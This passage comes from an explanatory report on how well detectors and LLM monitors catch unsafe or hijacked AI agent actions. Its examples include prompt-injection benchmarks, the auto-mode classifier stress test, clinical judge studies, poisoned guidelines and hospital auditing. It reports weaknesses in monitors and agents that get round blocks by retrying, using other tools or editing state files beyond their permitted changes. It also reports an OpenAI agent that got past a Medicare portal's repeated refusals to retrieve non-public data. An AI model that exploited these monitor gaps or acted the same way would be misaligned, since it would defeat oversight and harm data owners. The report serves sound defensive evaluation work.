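| New site | A children's hospital adopts the same agent | Normal doses there differ from those in the training data |
| Changed model | The vendor updates the model behind the agent or the monitor | The agent works in a different order, or the monitor judges the same action differently |
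| Drift in normal behaviour | In flu season, the agent places more orders per session | False alarms rise although nothing is wrong |
| Attackers who adapt | An attacker works out what raises alerts | Recall falls |

Testing can't reveal most of these changes if the training and test cases come from the same source. Six of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited include no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

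### Unfamiliar tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls that go to tools the detector saw in training:

Tool coverage = calls to tools seen in training / all tool calls

If the hospital replaces its ordering tool and 30,000 of the next month's 100,000 calls go to the replacement, coverage is 70%. Renaming a tool has the same effect on a detector that identifies tools by name, even if the agent behaves as before.

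Abbasi and colleagues lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test sessions. They changed nothing else and left each threshold at the value chosen in training:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
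| Baseline with tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network reading the order of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

Of the three detectors, the neural network ranks sessions best at 100% tool coverage and worst at 0%. The order changes near 50% coverage. The baseline with tool counts is ahead of the plain baseline at 78% coverage (0.853 against 0.830) but marginally behind it at 48% (0.825). The neural network falls behind the baseline with tool counts in the same range. A hospital that chose the neural network because of its test results could end up with the worst of the three detectors after a large software change.

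False alarms would probably cause trouble sooner than the ranking would. With no known tools, the neural network flags 74% of harmless sessions, so its precision at 2% prevalence would be at most 2.7% even if it caught every attack. In the original test, the figure was 24%.

Both failures come from inputs that never occurred in training. The baseline with tool counts compares the number of calls to each known tool with the training average. A session with no known tools is below average on every tool, and no training session was. The detector adds the same amount to the score of every such session, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven and pushes many harmless sessions over the old threshold. The order of these sessions then depends only on the other features. The detector learned the weights of those features for use together with the tool counts, and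 they rank sessions less well than the plain baseline's weights.

The neural network represents every unknown tool with the same code. That code never appeared in training, so the network's response to it is untrained.

Dropout, which randomly hides some inputs during training, is a partial remedy. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name in the training data with the unknown code 20% of the time, so that the network would learn to score sessions without it. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and performance on familiar tools did not get worse. With no known tools, dropout raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794, which is still below the plain baseline.

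In a harder test, the detectors were trained on four of AgentDrift's five fields and tested on the fifth, where every tool was new. The neural network's AUROC on medical sessions fell from 0.916 to 0.639, or to 0.747 with dropout. The plain baseline's AUROC barely changed.

Thresholds can fail even when a detector can process every input. Another detector uses a pretrained language encoder to convert the full text of each step into numbers, so it can process tool names that were not in its training data. It still ranked sessions well in the fields left out of its training, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% on medical sessions, and its recall fell from about 80% to 34.5% on banking sessions. A good AUROC at a new site therefore doesn't show that the old threshold will work there.

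New tasks reduced detection performance much less than new tools did. On 35 tasks that were absent from training, the AUROC of the neural network and of the baseline with tool counts changed by only about 0.02, which is within the margin of error. This result may be specific to AgentDrift, where all the tasks in a field share the same tools. In the evaluation of MCPShield, the AUROC of a detector based on tool names and similar metadata fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the test contained only new tasks.

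Tools also change more in AgentDrift than they usually do, because no two of its fields share a tool. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real agents, and when Abbasi and colleagues left out one group of its tasks at a time, the plain baseline did not consistently outperform the one with tool counts. The exact crossing point near 50% is unlikely to apply elsewhere, but any detector with a separate input for each tool could raise false alarms because of untrained inputs.

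### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on 2,686 AgentDojo runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage is 7.5%. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself and tested them on tasks left out of the training:

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
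|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Baseline with tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Neural network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Language-encoder detector | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency detector | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, open model (no training on either) | 0.930 | – |

A detector that scored sessions at random would get an AUROC of 0.5, so none of the detectors trained on AgentDrift had learned anything useful for AgentDojo. The baseline with tool counts flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones. The control showed that detectors trained on similar attacks can detect AgentDojo's attacks, so the poor result doesn't simply mean that those attacks are hard to detect.

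Low tool coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the two detectors that read text also failed. The benchmarks also differ in how the attacks were made, which agents produced the runs and what counts as a hijack. Abbasi and colleagues changed all of these at once and acknowledge they cannot tell which difference is responsible.

AlignmentCheck, the LLM monitor, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930. It judges whether each action serves the user's request, a criterion that stays the same when the tools change. This may explain its success, but the study can't confirm it. The result may also overstate its performance, because Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo. Even with this AUROC, the alerts would not be usable, because with the open model and the released decision rule, about nine in ten would be false at 2% prevalence.

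Changing the model behind AlignmentCheck had opposite effects on the false-positive rate in the two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, replacing the open model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut the rate from 17.3% to 3.8%, with almost the same recall. On AgentDrift, it raised the rate from 22.1% to 31.3%. The open model belongs to the same family as the one that generated AgentDrift, which may have helped it there. Some of Sonnet's false alarms on AgentDojo were refusals to answer, which the released rule treats as alerts. Without them, its false-positive rate would have been 2.8%. An operator who switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that error rates will improve.

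The study also tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. Only 392 of the AgentDojo runs were harmless, and a single older model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked runs. The result also depends on which runs count as harmless. When Abbasi and colleagues also counted 4,987 runs with failed attacks as harmless, the AUROCs of the transferred detectors rose from chance level to between 0.57 and 0.65, which is still poor.

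### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that happens to separate the classes in its training data but has little to do with the behaviour of interest. The word-frequency detector was a check for this. It counts words and pairs of adjacent words in a session and does not measure whether the agent obeyed the user, yet its AUROC was 0.999 within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo.

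On AgentDrift, the detector learned the wording typical of the language model that wrote the sessions. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in 5% of the attacked ones. Many other words differ in the same way, so removing one or two would not fix the problem. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. They also appear in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so a detector that looked for them would mostly detect attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded.

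*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports several shortcuts in its own data. 29% of the planted instructions name an address at the same invented company, and three-quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. The paper also tests a predictor that uses only the identity of the user, the company and the contacts in a session, and guesses the most common class for that identity in the training data. It correctly classified 86.1% of all test sessions and 98.2% of the medical ones. Always guessing the more common class would have been right 55.8% of the time.

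A dataset can contain a shortcut that some detectors don't use. When Abbasi and colleagues kept all the identities in the test set out of the training data, no detector got measurably worse. But their word-frequency result undermines another claim about the benchmark, because counting words was enough to catch attacks that Pinjari and Saint-Germain thought required a model of the sequence of actions. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had reached that conclusion after a simple detector based on surface features caught only 55.4% of attacks.

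Surface cues can also mislead language models. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used the model that had generated their sessions to check them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because the text looked suspicious. A manual audit found that nearly all the labels were correct. In a hospital, a monitor with this weakness might flag any message containing "urgent" and "transfer", including many routine ones.

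Attackers can control some of the cues that detectors use. When Abbasi and colleagues altered one of these cues, the recall of two detectors fell to almost zero, although they did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on an agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited includes attackers who adapt to the detector. In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, no attack succeeded against Claude with the classifier switched on. But according to Anthropic, the testers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than the three reported. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if attackers optimised against the system in use, as a determined attacker would.

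### The stress test of Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions for auto mode, the permission system for its coding agent. Ji and colleagues measured an 81% miss rate in an independent stress test. The rates differ mainly because the two evaluations used different cases.

The 128 requests are DevOps tasks, which involve running and maintaining software systems: cancelling jobs, deleting old files, restarting services and removing code branches. Each request comes with a list of what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. A language model checked every action that changed something against this list.

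| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 52 actions picked from real sessions | 142 actions in simulated tasks |
| How they became cases | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | The action went beyond the list of permitted changes |
| Harmless cases | 10,000 tool calls by employees | 111 actions that changed something |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0%, or 70.3% of the actions the classifier checked |
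| False-positive rate | 0.4% | About 20%, or 31.9% of the actions the classifier checked |

Ji and colleagues describe both of Anthropic's rates as coming from production traffic, but only the false-positive rate does.

Ji and colleagues also use a different unit of count. They count every change the agent made, including 93 edits to project files that the classifier never checked. These edits especially raised the miss rate in the file-deletion tasks, where it reached 92.9%. When the expected command was unavailable in those tasks, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state. The miss rate was 53.1% in job cancellation, where the agent used the proper command more often. How well these results carry over to other deployments depends on whether editing a project file can do real damage there. It can if the files control live servers, but a later review may catch a mistake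 in ordinary source code.

Even among the actions it checked on these tasks, the classifier blocked only 30% of the unsafe ones, and it also blocked 32% of the harmless ones, so a block was practically no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Retries account for some of the false alarms, since Ji and colleagues count each repeated attempt at a blocked command separately. When a task involved live systems instead of test systems, the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, yet the classifier still missed 74.7% of the unsafe actions.

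One likely reason is that the classifier doesn't receive the tools' responses. It can classify deleting many branches at once as risky, but it can't look up who owns a particular branch. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier rarely flagged the deletion of a single, precisely named branch belonging to someone else. A hospital's monitor would have the same difficulty with a clerk's search for one patient's results if it had no record of which patients the clerk was responsible for.

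The tasks are deliberately ambiguous but plausible. In one incident from the log that Anthropic describes, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Nobody knows how common such cases are. If they made up 10% of unsafe actions and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If they made up half, it would be 49%. Applying either published figure to another deployment therefore requires knowing the mix of cases there.

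The stress test used one agent model and simulated command-line tools, and it tested auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly in response to attacks by Apollo Research. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this red-teaming campaign as a pilot that combined attacks inserted into real coding sessions, existing monitoring benchmarks, and simulated agents that tried to get past the monitor.

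The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, mentioned earlier, was measured on a set that includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On the set that Apollo held back, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but Anthropic reports that it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on that set was also 12%, then out of 1,000 attacks the revised classifier would catch 60 that it had missed before and miss about 18 that it had caught, for a new miss rate of about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks Anthropic had not seen, although the same testers made both sets. Neither company's account of the campaign gives a false-positive rate for the revised classifier, so it is unclear whether it also raises more false alarms.

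Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. A hospital could similarly give its monitor the clerk's department and the day's appointments.

### Validating a detector locally

Published rates may not hold locally, so a hospital should test a detector on its own traffic before relying on it. It can start with a silent trial, in which the detector scores live actions but blocks nothing and sends no alerts to clinical staff. Existing safety checks stay in place, and a small review team reads the flagged actions soon enough to step in if a patient is in danger. The trial should include nights, weekends and any department with unusual work. The hospital can also use the trial to measure tool coverage, which requires only a list of the tools in the training data and a count of calls. If the vendor won't provide the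 list, the hospital can still compare false alarms across tools.

The hospital can then set the threshold on part of the trial and check it on the rest. Suppose it can accept 100 false alarms a month and the trial lasts one month. It sets the threshold so that the detector flags the 50 highest-scoring actions among the first 50,000. Only about five of those 50,000 actions are unsafe, so at least about 45 of the alerts are false. On the second 50,000, the same threshold should produce about 30 to 70 alerts if alerts occur independently. A count of 300 would mean that the traffic had changed or that false alarms come in large clusters, and the hospital would need to find out which before going live.

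Resetting a detector's threshold can control the number of alerts, but it doesn't change how the detector ranks sessions, so the alerts may still miss unsafe actions. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field, choosing the value that reproduced the original alert rate. This cut the false-positive rate of the baseline with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when they adjusted the neural network for a 2% attack rate, its recall fell to 12–27%.

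The trial month would contain only about ten unsafe actions, too few to measure recall, so the hospital also needs test cases made by inserting faults into copies of its own trajectories. With 200 such cases and a recall of 90%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault inserted, but the tools, patients and working habits in the test cases would be the hospital's own.

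A silent trial can't show how people and agents will react once the detector is live. An agent might respond to a block by retrying, or by using a different tool to get the same result, as happened in the auto mode stress test. The hospital could check for this in a copy of its record system with blocking switched on, then start with one department.

After launch, the number of alerts helps detect drift in harmless traffic, but it is a poor guide to missed cases. The detector in the earlier hospital example raises about 1,009 alerts a month, and chance alone could move that total by 60 in either direction. If its recall fell from 90% to 50%, it would raise only four fewer alerts a month. The hospital could not detect that drop from the monthly total, so it has to rerun the inserted cases at regular intervals to check recall.

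It should also repeat the test after any change to the agent's model, the monitor's model or instructions, or the tools. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns when developers release new monitor versions or when the monitored models become riskier. Results can go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with OpenAI's permission reviewer using versions from mid-July, and noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before publication.

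For a routine update, the hospital can run the old and new versions side by side on the same traffic and have reviewers read only the actions that one version flags and the other doesn't. It should also run both versions on the inserted cases and list every case that the old version caught and the new one missed. Overall recall can rise despite such losses, as it did in the Apollo test. Each test also needs some new inserted cases, including any real incidents since the last test, because a vendor that has seen the old cases may have tuned the detector to them.

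## Detecting unsafe actions by clinical agents

A hospital that builds test cases from its own trajectories has to decide what misuse would look like there. The obvious candidates all have legitimate counterparts:

| Misuse | Example | Legitimate care that leaves a similar record |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised record access | A clerk asks the agent for a neighbour's test results | An emergency doctor opens the record of a patient whom nobody in the department has treated |
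| Improper prescribing | A doctor has the agent draft opioid orders in a relative's name | A palliative-care team orders opioids at many times the usual dose |
| Action on planted instructions | Hidden text in a referral letter tells the agent to send the patient's record to an outside address | A genuine letter asks for the record, and the agent sends it to another hospital |

Emergency access is hard for an anomaly detector to judge because it is meant to depart from the usual pattern. Many record systems let staff override an access restriction if they give a reason, a procedure known as "breaking the glass". When a doctor does this at 3 a.m. for an unconscious patient, there is no appointment, referral or earlier contact with the patient to explain it. The same is true when someone is snooping, and a snooper can also type in a plausible reason.

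Rare treatments cause a similar problem with doses. Someone with rheumatoid arthritis might take 15 mg of methotrexate a week, while a patient with bone cancer can receive up to 20 g in a single infusion. A detector trained only on arthritis patients' doses would score the infusion as a more than thousandfold overdose. It can avoid this error if it has access to the diagnosis. Access to the diagnosis may not help with the opioid orders, since a doctor willing to misuse the agent could also enter a false one.

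### What a judge needs to see

Ghafouri's November 2026 study measures how well language models recognise unsafe clinical actions and how much that depends on the information available to them. The unsafe actions it covers are errors rather than misuse.

Two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, acted as agents. Each made two attempts at the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and at 15 additional tasks about replacing potassium or magnesium, for a total of 1,260 runs. Fewer than half passed the benchmark's grader. Ghafouri kept 137 runs that passed both the grader and the stricter rule-based checker, and added 56 scripted trajectories where no suitable run existed. Of the 34 medication orders, 32 are scripted.

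Ghafouri then copied these correct trajectories and put one error into each copy, which gave 416 faulty trajectories across the eight error types. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a number, to check that the judges weren't reacting to the editing itself. Six open models judged every trajectory separately, without knowing which ones belonged together.

The main measure is paired discrimination, which compares a judge's verdicts on the two versions of the same run:

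Paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty version flagged − pairs with only the correct version flagged) / all pairs

Discrimination equals recall minus the false-positive rate on the matching correct runs. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and flags both versions in 50 of them, only the faulty version in 5 and only the correct version in another 5. Its recall is 55%, but its discrimination is zero because it flags correct versions just as often as faulty ones. A judge that flags everything also gets zero.

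Ghafouri varied what the judges could see. These are the averages when the instructions told them to look for errors step by step:

| Shown to the judge | Discrimination, error leaves final answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes final answer | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
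| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges were useless when they saw only the final answer. Under a more general instruction, they flagged 56% of correct trajectories and still could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. A better model could not fix this, because if an agent skips the laboratory check and gives the same final answer, the judge receives exactly the same text as if the agent had done the check. Errors that changed the answer were no easier to detect, probably because a wrong potassium value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't look it up.

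With the full trajectory, overall discrimination was 0.75 (95% interval, 0.70 to 0.80). Most of the improvement over tool calls alone came from the record system's responses, which added 0.39. Rewording the instructions without changing the evidence changed the result by at most 0.10.

The second row of the table resembles the input Anthropic gives its coding agent's monitor. For clinical orders, leaving out the agent's reasoning doesn't seem to hurt detection and may even help, since judges shown the reasoning were worse at spotting misreported values, by 0.18. Leaving out the responses makes detection much worse. However, Anthropic hides the responses because of the risk of planted instructions, and none of Ghafouri's trajectories contains any, so the study doesn't show whether a clinical monitor that reads the responses would be easy to manipulate.

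### Which errors get through

The judges' results with the full trajectory vary a lot by type of error. The figures here are recall:

| Error | Cases | Average judge | Majority of the six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Order contradicts laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
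| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Recall alone is especially misleading for skipped laboratory checks. Paired discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the other four types, including skipped laboratory checks. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped check, so a discrimination of 0.74 or less means that they also flagged at least a fifth of the matching runs in which the agent had done the check.

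Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, with a discrimination of 0.45. In the two highest severity tiers, all 18 errors that a majority of judges missed were misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value disagreed with the record. Those judges apparently didn't think a wrong number made a run unsafe, which a clearer instruction might correct.

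The overdose results are more alarming, though only nine of the trajectories contain a tenfold overdose. Five of the judges, including the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, flagged all nine. MedGemma 27B, Gemma's counterpart and the only judge with medical training, missed four. Nine cases are far too few to show that medical training makes judges worse at detecting overdoses, but a hospital shouldn't choose a monitor just because it is marketed as a medical model.

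Using more judges helped only a little because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together reached a discrimination of about 0.85, against 0.81 for the best single judge. Adding the rule-based checker helped much more. The checker can't recognise a wrong code, which the judges do well, but it always tests whether the laboratory check came before the order. An alert from either the checker or a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors. For every type except misreported values, one of the two caught all the cases, so the dozen or so errors that both missed must all be misreported values, about one in five of that type.

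Two features of the test limit what the 97% shows. Ghafouri included a trajectory as correct only if the checker passed it, so the checker could not raise false alarms in this test. Ghafouri also wrote both the checker and the errors, and the checker may do less well on errors written by someone else. The unmodified runs offer some reassurance, because the checker flagged only nine of the 587 that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the result that would justify the decision.

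### What the alerts would be worth

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B had the highest discrimination, at 0.81. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained errors, only 25% of the strongest judge's alerts would be true, and if 5% did, 63% would be. These figures match Gemma's recall of 85% and about five false alarms in 193 correct runs. At the same rates, if 0.1% of runs contained errors, about 3% of alerts would be true.

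Discrimination gives lost recall and extra false alarms equal weight, which suits common errors better than rare ones, so a hospital may not want the judge that scores highest on it. The smaller gpt-oss 20B scored 0.69 because it missed 29% of errors, but it flagged only 1% of correct runs. If 1% of runs contained errors, about 40% of its alerts would be correct. The comparison between judges is uncertain because it rests on about two false alarms against five.

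A prevalence of 1% is probably too low for agents as weak as these two. The checker flagged 25% of the 1,260 unmodified runs, mostly for missing laboratory checks, wrong orders and orders that the agent claimed to have sent but hadn't. At a prevalence of 25%, more than 90% of Gemma's alerts would be correct if its error rates stayed the same. Unintentional errors may be common enough in clinical agents for an imperfect judge to be quite useful, but misuse is presumably much rarer.

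Misuse may also be harder to detect. The most similar error in the study is acting on the wrong patient, which the judges caught almost every time. But in those runs the task named one patient and the agent acted on another, so a judge could find the error by comparing the two. When a clerk asks for a neighbour's results and the agent fetches them, the action matches the request, so the same comparison would not reveal the misuse.

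The setting is also simpler than a hospital. All runs took place in one simulated record system, which acknowledged orders without saving them, and the agent had at most eight rounds to finish a task. Each faulty run contained exactly one error.

### Learning the normal workflow

A detector can instead learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a clinic-triage agent. The agent reads a patient's description of symptoms, gets a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a tool to recommend departments, and then fetches a checklist for the visit from each one. It can choose among 18 departments.

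TraceAegis builds its picture of normal behaviour from past sessions in three steps:

1. It gives each tool a level according to the order of calls. Here the keyword tool comes first, the recommendation tool second and the departments third, in any order.
2. It splits each session into short paths through those levels. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one path that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
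3. A language model merges similar paths into a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis raises an alert if a new session contains a path it has not encountered before. If every path is known, a language model checks whether the symptoms fit the rules. The detector needs only the tool calls and their responses, which a network gateway can record. A hospital could therefore use it with a vendor's agent whose instructions and reasoning the hospital can't inspect.

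The clinic dataset has 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions follow an unfamiliar sequence, for example because a user asks the agent to search for sensitive files or a tool's response contains malicious instructions. In the other half, the sequence is familiar but the content is wrong, as when the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Some of the abnormal sessions are therefore real misuse, which Ghafouri's study lacks, and others are closer to tool malfunctions.

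With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying language model, TraceAegis had a precision of 96.7% and a recall of 96.3%. These figures and the reported accuracy fit together only if the test contained about 300 normal sessions, roughly as many as abnormal ones. The false-positive rates and the last column in this table follow from that:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 in the test | Precision at 1% prevalence |
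|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5.0% | 0.850 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 96% | 3.3% | 0.965 | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 78% | 2.0% | 0.865 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 97% | 7.7% | 0.948 | 11% |

TraceAegis improved every metric with DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-OSS-120B, it found many more of the abnormal sessions but nearly quadrupled the false alarms. F1 rose on the balanced test, but the precision a clinic would get if 1% of sessions were abnormal fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues present both results as clear improvements. For GPT-OSS-120B, that is fair if recall matters most, but rather generous if someone has to review the alerts.

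The bigger worry for a hospital is the rule that any unseen path is abnormal. The first referral to a newly opened department will produce an unseen path, and so will an emergency in which the agent skips a step. The normal sessions in the dataset come from simulated ordinary requests, so the 3.3% false-positive rate is probably optimistic for a hospital that sees unusual patients every day. A test with a few hundred rare but proper referrals would show how the rate changes. The triage task is also among the most orderly in clinical work, because the agent follows a fixed workflow and doesn't prescribe anything.

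### When the source itself is false

An agent that follows its instructions faithfully can also do harm if someone has tampered with the guideline it relies on. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice such tampering. They wrote 500 emergency and inpatient cases. For each case, the model saw two excerpts from a guideline, one authentic and one with a single harmful alteration, and had to choose which to trust. Across 21 models and 10,500 choices, the models picked the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

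The alterations most likely to hurt a patient were the ones the models handled worst:

| Alteration | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Wrong dose | 54.2% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Text ordering the model to prefer this version | 43.8% |
| Invented citation | 39.3% |
| Marked as out of date | 11.9% |

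These rates are approximate at best, because the counts behind the full breakdown add up to 12,002 choices, more than the models made. The general pattern is still plausible, since a model can spot "archived" in a heading without knowing any medicine, whereas nothing on the page shows that a warning is missing.

Much of the failure came from the order of the excerpts and had little to do with medicine. The models chose whichever excerpt came first 72.7% of the time. They picked the authentic guideline in 82.3% of cases when it came first and 36.7% when it came second. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, they described the excerpts as equivalent. A rate near 50% is therefore hard to interpret as gullibility. The models seem more likely to have found no difference between the excerpts and chosen the first, and the task gave them no way to reject both.

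Omar and colleagues gave the models no tools and only one turn, so the study measures a single judgement that an agent would have to make and does not test the actions that would follow. If an agent retrieves a guideline that lists ten times the correct dose and orders that dose, an LLM monitor that checks the order against the guideline would approve it. A monitor that relies on its own medical knowledge might miss the error just as the agent did. Comparing each retrieved guideline with an approved copy kept by the hospital would work better here, because it catches any alteration without anyone having to judge what the alteration means.

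### Auditing who opens which record

None of these three studies involved an agent caring for real patients, so they provide very little evidence of how well a detector would work on a deployed clinical agent. Hospitals do have experience monitoring their own staff for some of the same misuse, though.

The closest parallel is record-access auditing, in which hospitals log who opens each patient's record and privacy staff search the logs for accesses without a good reason. One simple rule checks for a link between the employee and the patient's care, such as an appointment in the employee's department. Another checks for a personal link, such as a shared surname or street, which might explain why the employee was curious about the patient.

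Suppose, for illustration, that staff open 20,000 records in a month, 10 of them improperly. Many proper accesses have no recorded link to care because someone is covering a shift, answering a phone call or sorting out a bill. If 5% of proper accesses have no such link, the first rule raises about 1,000 false alarms. If it also catches 8 of the 10 improper accesses, its precision is 0.8%. Requiring a personal link as well might cut the false alarms to 20 and the true alerts to 4, for a precision of 17%. The privacy office could work through those 24 alerts, but the second rule will never catch someone who looks up a celebrity or sells records to strangers.

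Agents make snooping in patient records harder to detect. An agent may open several records to answer one question, for example when a search for a common name returns four patients, so a detector with a baseline learned from people would mistake this for snooping. The log may also show the agent's account instead of the clerk's. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises firms to give every agent its own account and to log its actions where the agent can't alter them. That is sensible, but a hospital also needs to record who made the request so that it can check whether that person has a connection to the patient, such as being a neighbour.

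### Software that looks for stolen drugs

Hospitals also use software to detect drug diversion, the theft of controlled drugs by staff. The software compares the amounts taken from medication cabinets with the amounts recorded as given to patients and the amounts staff reported discarding. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case at Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga, which used an AI-based program, Sentri7.

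In March 2025, a nurse anaesthetist in Tennessee began taking fentanyl left over from operations, according to an order by the state's Board of Nursing. He took it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around 30 June, colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and lost his job. The hospital then audited his records for those four months and found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, as well as other discrepancies that the board said "should have been flagged".

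The reason Sentri7 missed them is in dispute. The board wrote that the software was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital, but gave no details. Speaking generally and not about Erlanger, an executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells Sentri7, told reporters that the software has no learning phase because it trains on nine to 12 months of a hospital's past data at installation. Terri Vidals, a diversion consultant, suspects user error, since leftover drugs are "the most basics of basics" for such software. Jacob Smith, who heads drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found these programs less effective in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. Wolters Kluwer said it remained confident in its software but would not discuss the case, and the hospital also declined to comment.

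If Smith's explanation is right, this is another example of a detector losing recall in a setting that works differently from the rest of the hospital. Some of the thefts may also have left no discrepancy for any software to detect. The nurse's own account implies that he took fentanyl dozens of times, yet the audit tied only about five occasions to missing drugs that Sentri7 should have caught. He may have recorded some of the stolen doses as thrown away, which would have made the numbers match. His colleagues caught him through evidence that was not in the data.

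The software had looked excellent in an earlier test, a peer-reviewed 2022 study that ran it on two years of data from 10 hospitals. The data included 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs, and the software found all of them, between a week and 18 months sooner than people had. The study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Even at face value, 22 out of 22 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 13%. More importantly, the test has the same weakness as an incident log, because it could include only thieves who had already been caught.

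One failure at one hospital can't show how often the software fails. CBS News reports that hospitals don't have to disclose that they use such programs or report malfunctions to anyone, and that three experts in the field said they had never seen a failure like this one documented publicly. More than 1,500 hospitals use the main competing product alone. If monitoring of clinical agents develops in the same way, hospitals will have thousands of deployments and hardly any published error rates.

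### Finding out two months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI research agent in internal testing broke into a government health portal, and OpenAI did not find out until August. The agent was not a clinical one, but the case is useful because its timing is unusually well documented.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held aggregated statistics on healthcare use, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026),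 OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had no authority for what they did.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, in an e-mail to an address for tips from the public, and government staff first read it the following afternoon. The portal's owner had noticed nothing, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. He also said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way round.

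This case would count as a success in a recall figure, although an alert in August could only help with the clean-up. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". The dates support his claim, though he has a commercial interest in selling monitoring.

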